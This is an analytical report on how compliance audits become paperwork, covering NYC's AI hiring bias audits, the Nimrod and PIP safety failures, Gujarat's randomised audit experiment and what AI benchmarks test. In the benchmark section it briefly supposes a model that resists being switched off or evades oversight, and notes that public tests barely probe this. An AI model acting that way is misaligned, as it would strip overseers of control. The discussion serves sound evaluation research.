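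### What the law requires

The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the main duties. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

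These duties fall on the employer, even though most employers rent their tools from a vendor. The auditor doesn't need the city's approval, but can't be someone who helped develop the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The threshold resembles the "principal basis" test for US federal agencies and has a similar weakness. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

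### How the impact ratio works

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a CV screener advances 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 27%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.27/0.30, or 0.9. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

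US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this or any other limit.

A ratio above 0.8 can hide serious discrimination. The city lets auditors combine data from several employers and from different kinds of jobs. Suppose an auditor combines applications for two jobs, and the men and women who applied for each job were equally qualified.

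| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 120 of 200 (60%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Engineer | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 1.21 |

The tool selected women at two-thirds of the men's rate for one job and half the men's rate for the other. Women still had a higher selection rate than men overall, but only because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. The published audit would therefore give women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.82. Both are above 0.8, and a reader might even think that the tool slightly favours women.

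Some tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

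### What the audit leaves out

The ratios that Local Law 144 requires don't cover age, disability or pregnancy. According to Wright and colleagues, the federal employment regulator settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias in 2023, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor who calculated only the required ratios would have missed that bias.

The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether a tool is accurate, or whether the qualities it measures matter for the job. A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app inflated everyone's scores equally, its impact ratios would also be close to 1.

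Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for small groups can be skewed by chance. In a pool of 2,000 applicants, a group making up 2% has 40 members. Even if the tool treats them the same as a large group with a selection rate of 30%, there is about a one in five chance that it will select 9 or fewer of them, which would put their selection rate at 0.75 times the large group's or less. But the exclusion mostly affects Indigenous applicants, who are among the people with the most reason to worry about bias, so the audits provide the least information about them.

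Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to change anything because of a poor ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 could publish the figure, keep using the tool and still comply. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, however, and the employer might lose a discrimination case if the applicant's lawyer used the audit as evidence. The department refers discrimination complaints to a different city agency.

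This gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost much more.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as though they were applying for jobs. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

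The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools only advise. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it underrepresents other kinds of work. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

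Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. If those auditors are right, the published ratios make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

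This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to. A full audit has about 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and fourteen combinations, and a single low ratio puts the audit in the 53%. Some of the low ratios may be chance results from small groups. All of them came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing men with women alone.

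In 83% of the audits, the data behind the ratios was missing the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it was missing this information for most applicants. This could change the ratios a lot. Suppose a tool selects 150 of 500 men and 120 of 500 women, and another 200 applicants don't state their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.8. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 120 out of 700, or 17%, and the ratio would fall to 0.57. If the tool selected all 200, the ratio would rise to 1.52.

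Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors can also use test data if an employer has too few real records, and about 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Ratios calculated this way are weak evidence of how a tool treats real applicants. The department set no requirements for test data, to allow flexibility while good practice developed.

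Employers were also inconsistent about repeating their audits. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting. The firm sells these bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection.

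DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one case of non-compliance when it reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated the possible cases, so the true number might be lower.

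The department relied mainly on complaints to find offenders. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even with a working helpline, complaints would miss some violations, because applicants often have no way of knowing that software rejected them.

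Lack of expertise was another problem. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) says that the department wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. The city's technology office could have helped, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department didn't consistently ask it whether particular tools came under the law.

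In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies repeat their audits each year, and examine the audits more thoroughly. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also refused to investigate all 17 possible violations, though it said it might look at some. Because it waits for complaints instead of searching for violations, the department has little basis for claiming that non-compliance isn't widespread.

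Enforcement in general became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the department's actions in the first months of the year, none of which was a case under Local Law 144. They concerned hidden fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees.

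By November the department had a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could include this one. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department is therefore better equipped to check bias audits than it was during the Comptroller's review, but these changes are too general to show that it now checks them.

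### One easy number without a merger

New York City's rule covered fairness alone, and testing still narrowed to a single statistic. This is evidence against the idea that testing narrows because a rule combines fairness with other properties. City officials chose the statistic, so the narrowing began as a decision about what to require rather than a change in what companies chose to test. But the statistic was only a minimum, and auditors could also examine age, disability or accuracy. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law requires.

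This fits the prediction that developers and auditors will favour easily checked results within each property as well as between properties. The evidence is incomplete, because employers may run other tests privately and have good reason not to disclose unflattering results.

The case also complicates the argument that companies do easy tests at the expense of hard ones. An impact ratio is among the easiest evidence to produce, yet few employers published one, and the city overlooked possible faults in those it reviewed. In the multitask model, the reward for publishing a poor ratio could even be negative, because the employer risks a lawsuit and gains nothing. Companies put effort into easy tests only if somebody asks for the results and checks them. An agency that struggled to check ratios would find it much harder to judge a gas company's simulated surges.

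### Is a narrow audit better than none?

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it produced public evidence where there had been none. Before the law, nobody outside these companies could have compared 116 audits or discovered that the low ratios all involved race. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but still think it useful because it makes employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether that helped applicants, because the people who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires employers to publish ratios for human recruiters.

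A narrow audit could be worse than none if people mistake it for a broad one. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. An employer that believes such claims may decide it doesn't need to test for anything else. There is no good evidence on how often this happens, and an employer that had never planned any other tests loses nothing by doing this one.

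On balance, the defence seems right, because most of the faults are in how the city designed and enforced the audit, and it could fix several of them easily. It could require employers to report the ratio at the cutoff score they use to choose people for interview, separate the results by job, and show how far missing data could change them. A central register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would make missing and outdated audits easier to spot.

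Other states have tried different incentives. Cunningham and Witt explain that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against any legally protected group, but it doesn't require an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require one either, but courts can consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding discrimination claims. Connecticut employers would have a reason to test for age discrimination, because an older applicant who sued could ask what they had done to prevent it.

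## When safety assurance itself became paperwork

Keeping safety separate from fairness has not always been enough to protect it. Long before AI regulation, governments wrote rules mainly to prevent physical harm, and people working under them didn't have to produce fairness statistics. But in the cases of a British military aircraft, a French breast implant and the factories of an Indian state, these people mostly didn't search hard for dangerous faults. The Indian case is the most useful for regulators because economists tested a remedy there in a controlled experiment.

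### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

According to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, ran into a bay in the aircraft and ignited on a hot duct. The crew couldn't reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages, adding one duct in about 1969, another in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

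From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. The manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The company nevertheless gave the impression that the job was complete, and Haddon-Cave concluded that it had deliberately concealed how many such hazards there were. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports, and the project team didn't read them carefully.

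One of the hazards that BAE Systems left both open and unclassified was H73, a fire caused by the hot duct. The project team later rated it "Tolerable". The danger that probably destroyed the aircraft therefore already had a number and a risk rating in the file, which would have satisfied an auditor who checked only that the file covered duct fires.

Haddon-Cave called the exercise a matter of paperwork and box-ticking because nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even a failure-free 30-year record would, on its own, justify only even odds of another 30 years without a failure. But the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks, and a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

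The people who knew the aircraft best could have pointed this out, but hardly anyone at its home base, RAF Kinloss, knew the safety case existed. According to an inspectors' guide from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, by the judge Haddon-Cave (2017), lists twelve common faults in military safety cases. For example, the people writing them gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors looked more at how people had produced the document than at what it contained.

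The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had already heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. ONR, the nuclear regulator, now includes the list of faults in its guide, so it evidently thinks the nuclear industry could make the same mistakes.

The review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to stop authors from starting with the conclusion. It also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short and easy to understand. Haddon-Cave also called for an independent airworthiness authority. In 2017 he still described safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly.

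These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on expert judgement about one accident and some similar inquiries. The finding that a careful safety case would have prevented the fire has the same basis, but it is fairly convincing because BAE Systems had already identified the hazard and somebody only needed to assess it properly.

### A separate document in a shared budget

The Nimrod had a dedicated safety rule, but the organisation responsible for its safety also had other targets. *The Nimrod Review* describes a ministry under orders to cut its logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had pushed safety aside, and that managers had given too little attention to a 1998 report warning of low staffing and declining experience.

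This fits the multitask model well, because a 20% saving is easy to measure and the risk of a future fire is hard to measure. The easily measured target here was financial, so safety would still compete with cost even if a regulator removed every fairness requirement from a merged rule. The proposed independent authority would have helped by making safety the responsibility of people who had a different boss and no duty to find the savings.

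The paperwork may have taken resources from safety. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues this and puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million. It is unknown whether the ministry would otherwise have spent that money on maintenance.

### What the auditors of PIP didn't compare

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, sold breast implants under the EU's 1993 law on medical devices. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, approved PIP's quality management system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After breast implants moved into the highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design of PIP's implants and certified it in March 2004.

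The approved design used a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. But from October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a homemade gel based on industrial silicone. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. Because these implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation, and French courts convicted its managers of fraud.

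The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, shows how the fraud survived so many audits. The auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before each one. They also deleted purchases of the gel from the company's database. A lower court had noted that TÜV never took an implant from the production line for analysis.

A review of a quality management system examines how a company is supposed to buy, check and store its materials. PIP could show the auditors acceptable procedures for the Nusil gel while using a different gel. To find out what was in the implants, the auditors would have had to open one or arrive without warning.

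However, the auditors could also have caught PIP from its documents. PIP hadn't falsified its records of Nusil gel purchases, which showed that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. The auditors had inspected the purchasing department, but nobody compared what the company bought with what it produced.

TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds. Auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also saw no reason to investigate, since reported ruptures had stayed close to the average for other manufacturers until late 2009. This defence is reasonable for a year of unusually low purchases but much weaker for a year with none, especially since purchases had already fallen sharply from 2002.

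### Who was liable

In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court saw a notified body's work on medical devices as meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the notified body.

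The court also ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. The weakness of this rule is that an auditor who doesn't look for such evidence may never find any.

National courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. CMS (2017) reports that a German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2013 and that an appeal court agreed. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable that year, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision, and in February 2021 the Aix court ruled against TÜV in two other cases. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court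 accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each. It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents didn't prove the women had the certified model.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability. It agreed that the gap between purchases and production was itself a warning sign that should have led to a surprise visit. But it overturned the decision on damages, because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began, although the auditors could not have noticed the gap until November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that the appeal court in Lyon then took over all the remaining cases.

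Liability gives certifiers a reason to check more carefully, but here even the 2021 ruling came more than 18 years after the fraud began. An AI certifier might well discount a penalty that far in the future.

### What the 2017 device law changed

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device law. As adopted in 2017, the new law requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers' quality systems at least once a year and visit them unannounced at least once every five years. They must also test samples from the production line or the market.

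For the highest risk class, the notified body must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a company makes or buys match the number of finished devices. Nobody made this comparison at PIP. The fraud lasted more than seven years, so these rules would have required at least one unannounced visit during it. The Aix court thought surprise checks would inevitably have exposed the gel.

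It is harder to tell how well the new rules work against other companies. A dishonest manufacturer that expects surprise visits can keep its unapproved materials in another building. The law also covers all manufacturers, so researchers can't compare them with a similar group still under the old rules.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting factories to submit environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's pollution and send a report to the state regulator. On paper, an auditor couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

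Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, compared with an average of about 24,000 rupees under the old system.
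- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones.

To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at some of the other plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. The old fee was often too low to cover proper measurements, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

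| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors seem to have chosen figures in this range because they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings in this range.

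Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement. The 20% chance of a recheck was also a stronger threat than it sounds. An audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it invented the results for 15 plants, and each had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck would be about 96%.

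Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to gain from cleaning up.

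The pollution result depends partly on a few plants that were very dirty under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. The accuracy payments probably helped, since auditors under the new system reported much higher pollution as soon as the payments began, while reports under the old system didn't change. But the researchers introduced the payments for everyone in the new system at once, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. They also suspect that some of the changes would fail alone. A central fund, for example, wouldn't help much if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

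A regulator could use a similar system for AI. For the gas valve controller, it could assign a testing laboratory, pay it from a levy on the industry, and have a second laboratory repeat a random fifth of the simulated surges. This would expose invented results. However, both laboratories might use a simulator that leaves out the most dangerous kind of surge, and comparing their results would not reveal the omission. Gujarat's auditors had less of this problem because they knew which pollutants to measure.

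### When a checklist works

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a study of a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Before an operation, the team confirms who the patient is, where to cut and whether the patient has had any antibiotics they need. Before the patient leaves, the team counts the sponges and needles.

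The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the improvement, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching.

The results were much weaker when Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a study of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths within 30 days or during the hospital stay fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could be due to chance. The study was large enough that a reduction in deaths of much more than a fifth is unlikely, which conflicts with the near-halving in the earlier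 study.

The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape suggested that many teams in Ontario had ticked the boxes without really using the checklist. That is plausible, because hospitals reported very high compliance, and a hospital can make its staff complete a form more easily than it can make them talk to one another. But supporters of checklists could use the same explanation to dismiss any disappointing result. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, which may have left less room for improvement.

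Even so, the surgical list has an advantage over much compliance paperwork because most of its items are steps that directly protect the patient, such as giving an antibiotic or finding a missing sponge. When a company states on a form that it has a risk management procedure, the form only records that somebody wrote one. But even the surgical list wouldn't help with a danger that its writers had never considered.

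### Which causes recur

The most obvious explanation for these failures is that the inspected company paid the inspector, and this clearly mattered in Gujarat. TÜV also worked for the company it inspected, but the French courts found it negligent without needing to show that it had been lenient to keep a client. Payment explains the Nimrod failure poorly. The Ministry of Defence paid for the safety case and had strong reason to want an honest one, since its own crews flew the aircraft, but it still approved reports that its staff hadn't read carefully.

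All three cases involved people who accepted documents without checking them against the product. TÜV never analysed an implant, many of Gujarat's auditors probably skipped measurements, and nobody followed up the Nimrod's open hazards and dealt with the duct. Power's theory of auditing would predict this. The documents were still useful, because PIP's purchase records and the Nimrod's list of hazards both contained warnings, but someone had to read them suspecting that something was wrong.

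That suspicion was missing in all three cases. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, argues that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another to challenge its assumptions, and that the second is often missing. QinetiQ was supposed to challenge the Nimrod safety case but did not, so appointing an independent adviser is not enough. The Gujarat system worked better because it gave auditors a financial reason to be accurate and sent somebody else to check their work.

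The Nimrod and PIP cases are famous because they were failures, so they don't show how often dedicated safety regimes turn into paperwork. Gujarat is better evidence of that because the experiment included every eligible plant in two regions. Together, the cases show that a separate safety rule doesn't guarantee real safety testing. They don't show whether merging safety with fairness makes matters worse, because none of them compares a merged rule with a separate one.

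Of the remedies, the Gujarat package as a whole has the strongest evidence, at least where a second team can repeat the measurement. The facts of the PIP case support surprise visits and product samples well, but neither has had a controlled test. The Nimrod recommendations have the least evidence, although they address the hardest problem, finding a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

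## What benchmarks and developers' reports cover

If developers test most where results are easy to check, published tests should include many on everyday accuracy and bias but few on rare disasters. Several research teams have counted what is covered by developers' documents and by public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. At first, the totals seem to strongly support the prediction.

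### What 194,955 questions test

In 2025, researchers classified all 194,955 questions in six well-known benchmarks by the risks each question could reveal. They took their categories from the EU's Code of Practice: 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as making things up. Developers often cite five of the benchmarks in their own reports. The sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions.

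The researchers used a language model to classify the questions. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three models' labels with theirs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It then labelled the remaining questions. Finally, the researchers decided which categories contribute to each of the four risks that the Code always requires providers to assess.

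| Risk in the Code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight or self-replication |

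The 88.2% for manipulation in the first row is misleading. The figure is that high only because the researchers counted every question about made-up facts or biased answers as relevant to manipulation.

The small shares are probably overstated too. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 are about whether a model's aims match people's intentions, and most of those are exam questions on ethical theories. A model could answer them perfectly and still resist being switched off. Excluding the 813 leaves 31 questions, or about one in 6,300 of the total. More than half of the questions in the row on chemical to nuclear risks come from Humanity's Last Exam, because Gemini classified three-quarters of that exam as testing a tendency towards harmful deployment. A set of difficult academic questions seems unlikely to test that.

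Gemini's agreement with human experts is almost no evidence of how well it recognises questions about cyberattacks or weapons. If the final counts are right, these questions are so rare that a sample of 597 would most likely contain none. A better reason to believe the zeros is that a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

The first and second versions of the paper emphasise different shares. The first version pools all the questions, so a benchmark with 115,700 questions counts for far more than one with 790. The second version gives an average across benchmarks, which can be reproduced by calculating each category's share of each of the six benchmarks and averaging those shares.

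| What the questions test | Share of all questions | Average of the six benchmarks' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 18.6% | 31.2% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several categories. Bias drops from second place to third under the second method because nearly all the bias questions come from one benchmark, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which has 58,492 questions. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the other five benchmarks are about bias. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and accuracy rather than fairness or protection against catastrophe.

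The choice of benchmarks also determines much of the result. The researchers included a specialised test of bias but none of dangerous capabilities. Two developers they reviewed reported a biosecurity test called SecureBio, but the researchers left it out of their final six benchmarks. They acknowledge that companies arrange confidential tests with outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Their conclusion that public benchmarks can't satisfy the Code by themselves is well supported, but a company could report all six and still spend most of its testing budget on tests for biological weapons risks.

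### Turning the AI Act into tests

Another way to look for gaps is to start from the law and try to write a test for each requirement. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) did this for language models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. The AI Act's preamble lists seven principles based on the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. They used the six it defines, leaving out accountability, and ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since overtaken.

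| Principle | What the tests examine | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing | The whole principle, which depends on the wider system and its users |
| Technical robustness and safety | Misspelt or reworded questions, consistency, and prompts written as attacks | Corrigibility, or how easily people can correct or reverse a result |
| Privacy and data governance | Whether the model repeats copyrighted books or personal data | Training data that developers keep secret |
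| Transparency | General abilities, whether the model admits to being AI, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy | Explanations of why it gave an answer |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Stereotypes, and judgements or recommendations that change with a person's sex or other traits | Effects in a particular use, such as hiring |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Toxic text and the energy used in training | Long-term effects on society |

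Some existing tests don't distinguish one model from another. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data, because the available tests couldn't detect any memorised data. Guldimann and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the tests and not as proof of privacy. Every model also scored zero for traceability, but that score is informative because it reflects the fact that none came with a built-in watermark to identify its text.

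The safety row tests whether a model copes with spelling mistakes, avoids contradicting itself and keeps to its rules when a user tries to trick it. These are worthwhile tests of ordinary reliability and security, but none of them tests for catastrophic failure. The suite also includes prompts that ask for harmful content, but places them under societal wellbeing. It scores the answers with software that detects toxic language, so polite, well-organised help with a crime might get a good score.

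It isn't clear that fairness gets more attention than security and safety. The suite has five benchmarks for bias and discrimination and seven for robustness and security. All 12 models scored between 0.58 and 0.68 out of 1 for fairness, while their scores for robustness and safety ranged from 0.40 to 0.83. The two scales aren't comparable, but the spread suggests that bigger and newer models had improved at handling awkward inputs without improving much on fairness. We would expect a different pattern if developers had been working hard to look good on bias tests.

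The overall score has the same fault as China's pass rate for chatbots, because it lets good results in one area make up for bad ones in another. Guldimann and colleagues average the five measured principles, reasoning that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. One small model, Mistral-7B Instruct, scored only 0.40 for robustness and safety but 0.72 overall. It got 0.99 for privacy, where all the models did about equally well. Without the privacy score, its average would be 0.66. The researchers intended the suite for developers checking their own models, not as a public ranking, and a developer who reads the separate scores would see the low one for robustness and safety.

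COMPL-AI has since moved its benchmarks to a standard evaluation framework and is looking for new benchmarks that cover the Code of Practice. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development. It proposes identifying risky models by combining their capabilities with their results on safety benchmarks, but this requires benchmarks that are good enough to use.

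### The risks that developers name

Developers can mention a risk without testing for it, so the risks they write about are a rough guide to what they have in mind. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantial content. Most of these still contained the website's template prompt to fill in the section.

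The researchers used a language model to extract risks from the rest and removed duplicates, which left 2,863. They then compared the types of risk with 869 real incidents, mostly from news reports.

| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
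| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

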